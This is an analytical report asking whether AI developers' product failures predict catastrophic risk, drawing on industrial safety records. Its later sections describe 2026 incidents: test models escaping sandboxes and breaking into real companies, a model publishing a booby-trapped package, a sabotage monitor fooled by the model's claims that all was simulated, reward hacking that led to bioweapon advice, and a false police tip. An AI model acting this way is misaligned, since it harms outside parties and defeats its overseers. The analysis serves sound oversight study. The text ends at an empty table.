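Let a be the effort that a developer puts into its products, and b the effort that it puts into catastrophic risk. The developer gains w₁ for each unit of a and w₂ for each unit of b, whether in money, reputation or the satisfaction of doing the right thing. Its costs are

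½(a² + b²) + k·a·b

Because the efforts are squared, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how one effort affects the cost of the other. If k is positive, more work on products raises the cost of work on catastrophic risk, for instance because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, more work on products lowers that cost, perhaps because the same tools serve both.

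The developer chooses a and b to make its gains minus its costs as large as possible:

w₁·a + w₂·b − ½(a² + b²) − k·a·b

At the best choice, a little more of either effort would cost exactly as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions:

w₁ = a + k·b

w₂ = b + k·a

Rearranging the condition for products gives a = w₁ − k·b. Putting this into the condition for catastrophic risk gives w₂ = b + k·w₁ − k²·b, and therefore

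b = (w₂ − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

Suppose a scandal makes the public less tolerant of bad chatbots, so that the reward for product effort, w₁, rises from 2 to 2.5. The reward for catastrophic-risk effort, w₂, stays at 1.5. The developer puts more effort into its products whatever the value of k, but how its catastrophic-risk effort changes depends on k.

| Interaction between the efforts (k) | Catastrophic-risk effort when w₁ = 2 | Catastrophic-risk effort when w₁ = 2.5 |
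|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (they compete) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 (they do not interact) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| −0.5 (they help each other) | 3.33 | 3.67 |

When k is 0.5, the scandal leads the company to improve its chatbot and halve its effort on catastrophic risk. If w₁ rose to 3, that effort would fall to zero. An observer who took the better chatbot as a sign of a more careful company would be wrong in these cases, but right if k were −0.5.

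If developers differ mainly in the rewards they face for one kind of effort, the sign of k separates the two views fairly well. A negative k fits the carry-over view, and a zero or positive k fits the divergence view. But suppose one developer's executives value both kinds of care twice as much as another's. Doubling w₁ and w₂ doubles both a and b, whatever the value of k. Among developers that differ in this way, the one with the better product would also take more care over catastrophic risk, even if the two efforts compete inside each company. A positive k therefore counts against the carry-over view but doesn't rule it out.

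Nobody has measured k, and it probably depends on the period. In the last weeks before a launch, a developer has a fixed number of specialists and fixed computing power, so k is likely to be positive. Over several years, it can hire people and build tools that serve both purposes. Google, for example, uses some Gemini models to attack others and find prompts that produce bad answers. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this method yields thousands of examples an hour, and Google has extended it from policy violations to tone, helpfulness and neutrality. A developer with such a tool can probably apply it to another problem with little extra work. But those are all product matters, and finding out whether a model could get someone past the hardest steps in making a weapon takes different expertise, so the tool may save little work there.

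In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can reduce competition between tasks by making only one person responsible for each, and should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the harder-to-measure tasks to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without tempting the second to neglect anything. This is a good reason for an AI developer to keep its weapons testers apart from the people whose bonuses depend on a launch. The two teams still compete for money and computing power, however, and whoever divides these between them can see the launch team's results much more easily than the testers'.

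### "Shiny products"

Jan Leike described a conflict of this kind when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than today's. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research.

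The legal affairs website Lawfare noted that OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, yet Leike wrote that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute". Computing power used to answer ChatGPT users' questions cannot also run safety experiments, so k was positive in this case. ChatGPT users would have seen no sign of the shortage and may even have benefited from it.

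Leike knew his own team's resources first-hand, so his account of them is fairly strong evidence. His judgement of OpenAI's priorities needs more caution, because the head of any research team is likely to want more computing power and because he left for Anthropic, a rival (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). OpenAI defended its safety practices (Silicon UK, *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*), and Altman wrote that he appreciated Leike's commitment. Sutskever, who had led the same team, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

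OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment safety team, then left the team short. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The shortage alone can't establish that, since Superalignment was only one of the OpenAI teams concerned with such risks, but it does show that OpenAI's published commitments are a poor guide to its conduct.

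Leike's statement can also support the carry-over view, because a company can put effort into "shiny" new features and neglect to check how its chatbot behaves. Eleven months after Leike resigned, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. If a rush to launch products weakened both the testing of ChatGPT's behaviour and the work on catastrophic risk, the flattery was evidence of the more serious problem. Leike's account shows that launching products can compete with catastrophic-risk work, but it doesn't show whether making those products behave well does too.

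### Polish, brand protection and speech

A company that wants to sell its chatbot to banks and schools has good reason to keep it polite, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Training for politeness also works fairly well and shows results quickly. If, say, 90% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones produce a well-behaved chatbot, an observer who starts with a 0.4 probability that a developer is careless should lower it only to 0.39 after seeing good behaviour.

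How well a model follows its rules is also a poor guide to what it is capable of. *Gemini 2.5* reports that when Google used AI models to attack its chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the rules on dangerous content 43.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3%. Google also found that its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had generally grown from one model to the next. The newer model would have been more useful to someone who got around its rules, even though it broke them less often.

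Offensive output can result from a developer's decision about what its model may say. xAI deliberately made Grok provocative. Google made a milder choice when it trained Gemini to refuse fewer harmless requests. Its automated tests then counted more violations in some areas, but staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The real violations mostly followed explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for creative work such as historical fiction. Google was evaluating its own product, but its example shows how a developer can loosen its rules on speech while it maintains formal tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

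There is a serious case that offensive output isn't a safety matter at all. Adults can close the chat window when a chatbot insults them, but they can't opt out of an engineered epidemic. People also disagree about what is offensive, often along political lines, so a company that sets strict limits is making an editorial choice that many of its users will reject. Strict limits also cause failures, such as Gemini's needless refusals in 2024. If "safety" covers both bad jokes and biological weapons, a company can earn a reputation for safety by working on the jokes, and people who dislike that censorship may come to distrust efforts to prevent the weapons. On this view, Grok's rudeness reveals xAI's taste and politics, but nothing about how xAI would handle a dangerous model.

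This argument works best for rudeness and unpopular opinions. It is weak for the sexualised pictures of real women and children, who had not chosen to use Grok and could not avoid the harm by closing it. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking medication, which it may do politely.

It also assumes that the company got the behaviour it wanted, but xAI did not want Grok to praise Hitler. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a provocative chatbot can still ask why xAI failed to keep Grok within the limits xAI had chosen.

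## Do small failures predict disasters in other industries?

xAI's failure to keep Grok within its own limits would matter more if companies that make such mistakes tended to go on to cause catastrophes. AI has caused no catastrophe so far, so nobody can check this directly. Older industries have long records of both minor accidents and disasters, and safety researchers have argued about the link between them for almost a century.

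### Heinrich's triangle

The argument that small failures predict disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 injure nobody. These numbers form a triangle when stacked by severity, with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents. But his original data are not available and his categories were vague, so nobody can verify the ratio.

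Safety managers concluded from Heinrich's triangle that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio and have the same causes. If both claims are true, a company that halves its minor injuries will also halve its serious ones. *Accidents just happen*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, attributes this prediction to Heinrich's theory.

A stable ratio of minor to major injuries would not be enough to predict that reducing minor injuries will reduce major ones proportionally. Suppose that in one year an industry has 2,900 minor injuries and 100 major ones, which is Heinrich's ratio of 29 to 1. Falls cause 2,800 of the minor injuries and 20 of the major ones, while explosions cause the other 100 minor and 80 major injuries. If the industry halves its falls, minor injuries drop by 48% but major injuries drop by only 10%, because explosions cause most of the major injuries.

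The triangle became popular anyway, partly because minor injuries are common enough to count. For nearly 50 years, American companies have measured safety mainly by the total recordable incident rate, according to *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020). The rate is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that keep someone from their normal work, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers, and it can affect their insurance premiums.

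### Evidence against the triangle

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The federal board that investigates chemical accidents urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its American refineries. Former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired the resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel.

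The panel distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards include leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure, which can release dangerous chemicals or energy and kill many people at once. A refinery controls process hazards through equipment design, inspections, alarms and maintenance, and a campaign against slips and falls doesn't improve any of these.

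BP had emphasised personal safety for years, and its injury rates had improved significantly. It took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which the panel said created "a false sense of confidence". The panel found that all five of BP's American refineries had tolerated serious deviations from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious process risks. BP also had no reliable way of ensuring that the refineries promptly met its own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations.

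BP managed both kinds of safety at the same sites, yet one improved while the other had serious weaknesses, which counts against the carry-over view. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company focused on the task that was easy to measure. An AI developer could make BP's mistake by treating a fall in offensive replies as evidence that its tests for weapons knowledge are sound.

Still, Texas City is a single case, and the panel studied BP because of the disaster. It did not try to identify the causes of the explosion or compare injury rates with process accidents across companies. The refinery had also had two other fatal incidents in 2004, which were more relevant warnings than its injury rate. The panel also warned that years without a process accident can breed complacency, because "people can forget to be afraid".

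#### Injuries and deaths in construction

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the injury rate and deaths in the monthly records of ten construction companies. They also found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that predicting a company's future rate reasonably well took at least 100 months of data.

An example shows why the rate is so unstable. If a company records k injuries in a period, the number it should expect in such a period, given how safe it really is, lies with 95% confidence between roughly

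k + 1.92 − 1.96 × √(k + 0.96) and k + 1.92 + 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)

For one injury in 200,000 hours, this gives a range of 0.18 to 5.66 (2.92 plus or minus 2.74). The company's true rate could be anywhere from one injury every five or six years to more than five a year. If it has two injuries the next year, the range becomes 0.55 to 7.29, which mostly overlaps with the first, so the doubling could easily be random (Poisson) variation. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way.

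Hallowell and colleagues give the size of their dataset as 3.26 trillion worker-hours, which needs correcting. Their summary says the data cover 17 years, while the main text says 15. Over 15 years, that many hours would require about 109 million full-time workers at just ten companies. They may have meant billions, which would imply a believable 109,000 workers. This error need not affect the results, but it is a reason to treat the study with some caution.

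The finding about deaths is also inconclusive. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so their counts are even more subject to chance, and a study of ten companies could easily miss a real but modest link. Hallowell and colleagues concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, but not finding an association doesn't establish that.

Their case against using the total injury rate is stronger. The rate counts a cut finger that needs four stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out a falling beam that narrowly misses someone. Even if some types of minor accident predict deaths, the total would probably hide that link.

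#### Accidents at American airlines

Aviation seems to offer a better test, because a minor aircraft accident has more in common with a fatal crash than a cut finger has with an explosion. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang examined major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They correlated each airline's death risk (the probability that a passenger on one of its flights, chosen at random, would be killed) with its rate of nonfatal accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

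| Type of nonfatal event | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more nonfatal events had a slightly lower death risk, whereas these correlations should be positive if small failures predicted disasters. Barnett had presented the same correlations at a symposium (*World Aviation Safety Data*, 1997) and pointed out that the measure got worse as he removed minor events.

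The negative correlation is too uncertain to show that serious accidents are a good sign. Barnett and Wang do not state how many airlines they compared, but they included only those with annual revenues above $1 billion, so there cannot have been many. With ten airlines, a correlation of −0.34 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.80 to 0.37.

The correlation could also be negative because the most careful airlines reported the most events. Barnett and Wang did not test this, but differences in reporting should mainly affect minor incidents, which are easier to leave unreported than a serious injury or a badly damaged aircraft. The correlation is most negative for serious accidents, so reporting is probably not the main explanation. Another possibility is that some airlines were better at getting passengers out alive, which would turn fatal accidents into nonfatal ones.

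Chance is a simpler explanation, and another of Barnett and Wang's results supports it. From 1987 to 1996, the largest established airlines had 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million domestic flights. USAir accounted for more than half of the total when each accident is weighted by the share of passengers killed. If all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance that one of them had a share that large. In the previous decade, a passenger's risk of dying on a USAir flight had been about a fifth of the risk on the other airlines.

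If these airlines did not differ in death risk, no record of minor events could have predicted which of them would crash. In that case, the correlations would not be evidence that minor events are uninformative in an industry where companies do differ. Similarly, if every leading AI developer handled catastrophic risk about equally well, or equally badly, minor failures could not predict which of them would have a disaster.

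Barnett and Wang also report that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. More complete reporting may explain part of the increase. Anyone who judged safety by the incident rate would have thought that flying was becoming more dangerous.

### Evidence for a link

Researchers have found better support for Heinrich in mining, which has many more sites. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. US mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, gas or dust explosions, and fires that last more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore treated these as near misses.

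The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year. The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other three types of event.

| Event in the previous year | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
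| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect came from mine size, since mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. After the adjustment for size, ordinary injuries barely predicted future deaths, but disabling injuries and near misses still did. Each additional near miss multiplied the odds of a death by only 1.02, but ten more corresponds to an increase of about 22%.

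Yorio and Moore suggest an explanation, which they call speculative, for why near misses were more informative than most injuries. About 75% of the near misses were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. Many of the injuries that kept a miner off work for a day or two, however, may never have come close to being fatal.

The severity of injuries also predicted deaths. Mines that lost 1 to 16 working days to injuries were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none, after adjustment for hours worked. For mines that lost more than 100 days, the odds were 2.69 times as high as for mines that lost none. The researchers chose these categories after trying several others, so the exact figure deserves some caution. They concluded that reducing less serious accidents should reduce deaths, but by an unknown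 amount, and that there is no fixed ratio between the two.

The study did not adjust for the type of mine. Almost half of the sites were sand and gravel operations, and about a fifth were coal mines. Underground mines have more roof falls than open pits, and probably more deaths, however well their managers run them. Some of the association may therefore reflect how dangerous the work is rather than how carefully each company does it.

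#### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, because its worst accidents are so rare that researchers have to study other outcomes. For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, in the summer of 2010. Staff rated statements on topics such as whether their plant put nuclear safety ahead of production. The researchers averaged the ratings into a safety-culture score for each site and compared it with the site's performance that year and the next.

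| Measure of performance | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

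Plants with better scores mostly had fewer problems. Of the study's 11 measures, only the worker accident rate did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. This resembles what the Baker panel found at BP, although the 2011 correlation of −0.25 narrowly missed significance.

These correlations are useful to an outsider who can see a plant's shutdowns but not its culture. If a plant's shutdown record in 2010 was 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, the best guess is that its culture score was about 0.55 standard deviations below average (0.37 × 1.5). However, a plant with many shutdowns could still have had a better culture than most.

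Morrow and colleagues say they cannot show whether poor safety culture or the shutdowns came first. Staff who had recently been through an emergency shutdown may have rated their plant more harshly as a result, which would help explain why the correlation with shutdowns was stronger in the same year than in the next. More importantly for Heinrich's theory, the study includes no nuclear disasters. It links safety culture to small failures but doesn't show how much either has to do with a meltdown.

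#### O-rings and foam

The two space shuttle disasters can be traced unusually clearly to smaller failures. Before Challenger, NASA gradually came to accept damage to the O-ring seals, which is Diane Vaughan's main example of the normalisation of deviance.

The earlier damage was also a warning about cold weather. The night before Challenger launched in near-freezing weather, engineers compared only the flights with damaged seals and found no clear link with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above had damaged seals, while all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below did. If the seven cases of damage had been spread randomly over the 24 flights, the four coldest flights would all have had damage only about once in 300 times.

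The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The investigation board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Foam had come off the same part of the tank at least six times before, most recently in October 2002, when a piece hit one of the boosters. By then, NASA mostly treated foam loss as a maintenance problem.

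Engineers call events like these precursors, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) covers how to identify and model them. In the earlier cases of O-ring damage and foam strikes, the same part failed in the same way as in the later accidents, but less severely or in a place where it did less harm.

The warnings were much better at showing how a shuttle might be lost than when. Foam came off on more than 60 missions and caused a disaster on only one of them. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time.

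### The same hazard and the same controls

The cases suggest that a small failure helps predict a disaster when both involve the same hazard and would have to get past the same controls.

| Case | Small failures | Shared pathway with the disaster? | Did they predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's refineries | Slips, falls and other personal injuries | No | No |
| Construction | All recordable injuries | For some injuries | No link found |
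| US airlines | Incidents and nonfatal accidents | Probably for many | Unclear |
| US mines | Near misses, mostly rock falls | Yes | Yes, weakly |
| US mines | Ordinary injuries | For some injuries | Hardly at all |
| Nuclear plants | Unplanned shutdowns | Probably in part | No disasters to compare |
| Challenger and Columbia | O-ring damage and foam strikes | Yes | Yes, in hindsight |

A simple calculation shows how much the pathway matters. Suppose that a share f of a company's risk of disaster normally comes through a certain pathway, and that the company has m times as many small failures there as its competitors. If disasters through that pathway become more likely in the same proportion, and the rest of the company's risk is average, its total risk is

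1 − f + f × m

times the average. With three times as many small failures as its competitors, a company has 2.6 times the average risk if the pathway accounts for 80% of disasters, but only 1.1 times if it accounts for 5%. BP's falling rate of slips and falls was like the second case. The rate could have dropped to zero with little effect on the risk of an explosion.

Airlines fit the pattern worst. The same pilots, mechanics and aircraft are involved in serious accidents and fatal crashes, so the two should be positively correlated, but the correlation is negative. With so few airlines and no clear differences between them, the data are too weak to refute the pattern, but they do not support it.

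The reasoning can also become circular, because someone who knows which failures preceded a disaster can easily decide that the two shared a pathway. A fair test would specify the pathway in advance. For instance, if the pattern is right, rock falls at a mine should predict later deaths from rock falls much better than they predict deaths involving vehicles or machinery. Yorio and Moore counted all deaths together, so their results cannot show whether this is true.

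BP's personal and process safety shared executives and budgets, but Texas City showed that this was not enough to make one a guide to the other. The link was much closer in the shuttle cases, where the same joint or the same foam had to fail again. For AI developers, shared leadership is therefore a weaker reason to treat product failures as a guide to catastrophic risk than a specific control that has already failed.

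### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Yorio and Moore studied more than 27,000 mines. Morrow and colleagues studied 63 nuclear sites, which was enough to clearly distinguish the correlation of −0.37 between safety culture and shutdowns from zero. There are too few leading AI developers to reliably detect a correlation of that size.

Studying more developers would not help much while none of them has caused a catastrophe, because nothing can correlate with an outcome that is the same for every company. The nuclear researchers dealt with this problem by comparing one indirect sign of safety with another, and researchers studying AI developers can do the same. But they would still have to assume that poor practice leads to catastrophe.

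AI also changes too fast for records to accumulate. Construction companies needed at least 100 months of injury data before their past injury rates predicted future ones well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a complete record of its failures would cover only about 48 months by the end of November 2026. OpenAI has also replaced ChatGPT's underlying model several times, whereas the shuttles flew for years with essentially the same joints and the same kind of foam.

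The public record of AI failures is also worse, because it depends heavily on users and journalists. American mines have to report a roof fall even if nobody was nearby, and the government publishes the data for every mine.

Finally, engineers in the older industries mostly understood how a small failure could grow into a large one. For example, they could measure how deeply gas had burned into an O-ring and compare that with the ring's thickness. Nobody has a similar way to measure how close a misbehaving chatbot came to causing a catastrophe, or even to tell whether it was heading toward one.

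## Which kinds of failure say most about catastrophic risk?

Outsiders can't measure how close a misbehaving chatbot came to a catastrophe, but they can often find out what let the failure through. In older industries, small failures were most informative when they had to get past the same controls as a disaster. For AI developers, this suggests four questions to ask about any failure:

- Did it pass through the same release decision as a catastrophe would?
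- Were the same people responsible?
- Did the same technical control fail?
- Did the model behave in a way that could also lead to a catastrophe?

The answer depends on the type of catastrophe. If someone uses a model to build a weapon, the model has probably passed the developer's dangerous-capability evaluations, someone has approved its release, and its filters have let the requests through. If a model escapes human control, its training, its containment and the people monitoring it have all failed.

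Every developer's models may behave badly in the same way, so dangerous behaviour counts against a particular developer only if rivals' models behave better or the developer did something to make its own model worse.

### The four product failures

Google's inaccurate images are the weakest evidence about catastrophic risk by this test. Tuning an image generator to show a variety of people has no obvious counterpart in preventing a catastrophe. Gemini's other fault was refusing too many requests, which is the opposite of helping someone make a weapon. The people who ran the app were not in DeepMind at the time. The only link to catastrophic risk might be the release decision, if the council that reviewed Gemini's dangerous capabilities also approved the image feature.

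Bing's chatbot was probably continuing a quarrel, with no plan to harm anyone, when it made threats like those of a hostile AI in a film. The decision to release it is more worrying. If the reports of OpenAI's warning are right, Microsoft's leaders launched one of the most capable models in the world against its maker's advice, and they could face the same choice with a dangerous model. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. That lapse is even better evidence of how the company handles catastrophic risk, though hardly any user would have noticed it.

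OpenAI checked its GPT-4o update for serious dangers in the same process that failed to stop the model's flattery, and then launched the update despite its testers' unease. A dangerous model could also do well on tests while leaving testers with a vague feeling that something is wrong.

The flattery also shares a cause with some dangerous behaviour, because in both cases training rewarded the wrong thing. Rewarding GPT-4o for a thumbs up taught it to win approval, which is not the same as helping. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what its developer wanted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, and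 would give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was developing behaviour like this.

xAI's unreviewed changes mainly raise the question of technical control. If the company protects its filters against weapons requests with the same review system that failed to protect Grok's instructions, an employee could switch them off by accident. Outsiders don't know whether it does. Grok's behaviour is less worrying, since in May 2025 the chatbot mostly did what its instructions told it to.

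| Failure | Same release decision? | Same people? | Same technical control? | Same kind of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images | Possibly | Mostly not | No | No |
| Bing's threats | Probably | At the top | Not obviously | Barely |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Probably some | Not obviously | In part |
| Grok's unreviewed changes | Nobody made one | Probably, as xAI's safety team was small | Possibly | No |

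### Tests that reached the real internet

A series of incidents in 2026 comes much closer to catastrophic risk. They are not visible product failures, because the models were being tested and the public learned of most of the incidents from the testers.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was apparently looking for the answers to the test.

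The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three began as exercises in which a model had to break into an invented company's network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online.

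- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Each time, its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a booby-trapped program in a public software library. In about an hour, 15 outside systems ran the program. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
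- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it searched the internet for others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

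Meta and Google had similar incidents, described in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). At least four leading developers have therefore had a model break into a real company during a test. If most careful developers would have had such an incident in 2026, the incident alone is weak evidence of carelessness, and an observer has to look at how each one happened.

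#### Containment and monitoring at Anthropic

Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is part of a developer's work on catastrophic risk. An observer who learns that Anthropic ran such tests badly has learned of a failure in that work, and so does not need to guess ρ, the correlation between product care and catastrophic-risk care. Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight are also on California's list of catastrophic risks, although the damage here was far below the law's threshold.

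McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were mainly failures of containment, which long-established security practice could have prevented. This seems truer of Anthropic's incident than of OpenAI's, because a careful company can overlook a flaw that nobody knows about but can easily check before a test that a machine is offline. Anthropic made the more basic mistake, although OpenAI's models did something more alarming. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

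Anthropic's monitoring was also weak. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene, but the company watched only some high-risk tests in real time and mostly reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That is considerable evidence of care, but in this effort Anthropic overlooked tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

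Anthropic's longer assessment, published on September 9, includes a more troubling result. Anthropic ran a monitor, designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage by a model, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor relied on those statements. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The answer to the question about technical control is clearly yes here, because the monitor would have missed the incident and is meant to prevent something much worse.

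Anthropic had switched off the filters it puts on its public models because they would interfere with a test of what a model can do. It found that the filters on one public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence about how Anthropic contains its own models than about whether a customer could use one to attack somebody.

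#### A choice between two versions

The September assessment also connects Mythos 5's behaviour to a decision before its release. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One was trained on several tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for giving up. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in tests of its behaviour, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

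Given what Anthropic knew then, this decision was not reckless. The tasks were new, and the evidence that they made the model lazy was weak. But OpenAI made the same kind of decision when it launched the flattering GPT-4o. Both companies gave a model's appeal to users more weight than an ambiguous sign of trouble. In its pre-release system card, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

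Later tests gave different results. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and about a third for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the testing tool is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the large differences between models from the same company suggest that such behaviour is partly under a developer's control. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but in an experiment, more of the omitted kind of training reduced the biased reasoning Mythos 5 had shown.

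#### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had its own incident in July. It was deliberately testing models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in total by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code is public and open to contributions. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

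This incident shows almost nothing about Anthropic's containment or monitoring, because AISI ran the test. AISI had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which it said pushed the models to become more creative and more transgressive. It also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

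The test does show how the models behave, and models from two companies misbehaved, so part of the problem is common to the technology. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which looked again at why Mythos 5 attacked. The model may have made an honest mistake about what was real, but Anthropic found evidence against this explanation in the model's break-in during Anthropic's own tests. When researchers reran parts of that break-in with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

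#### The false tip

On July 18, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that these instructions did not rule out sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

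The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police heard about it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the event, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Although a false tip is far from a catastrophe, the delay bears on catastrophic risk because a developer that takes months to discover what its models have done on the internet could also be slow to discover something worse.

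| Event | When it happened | When the testers found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
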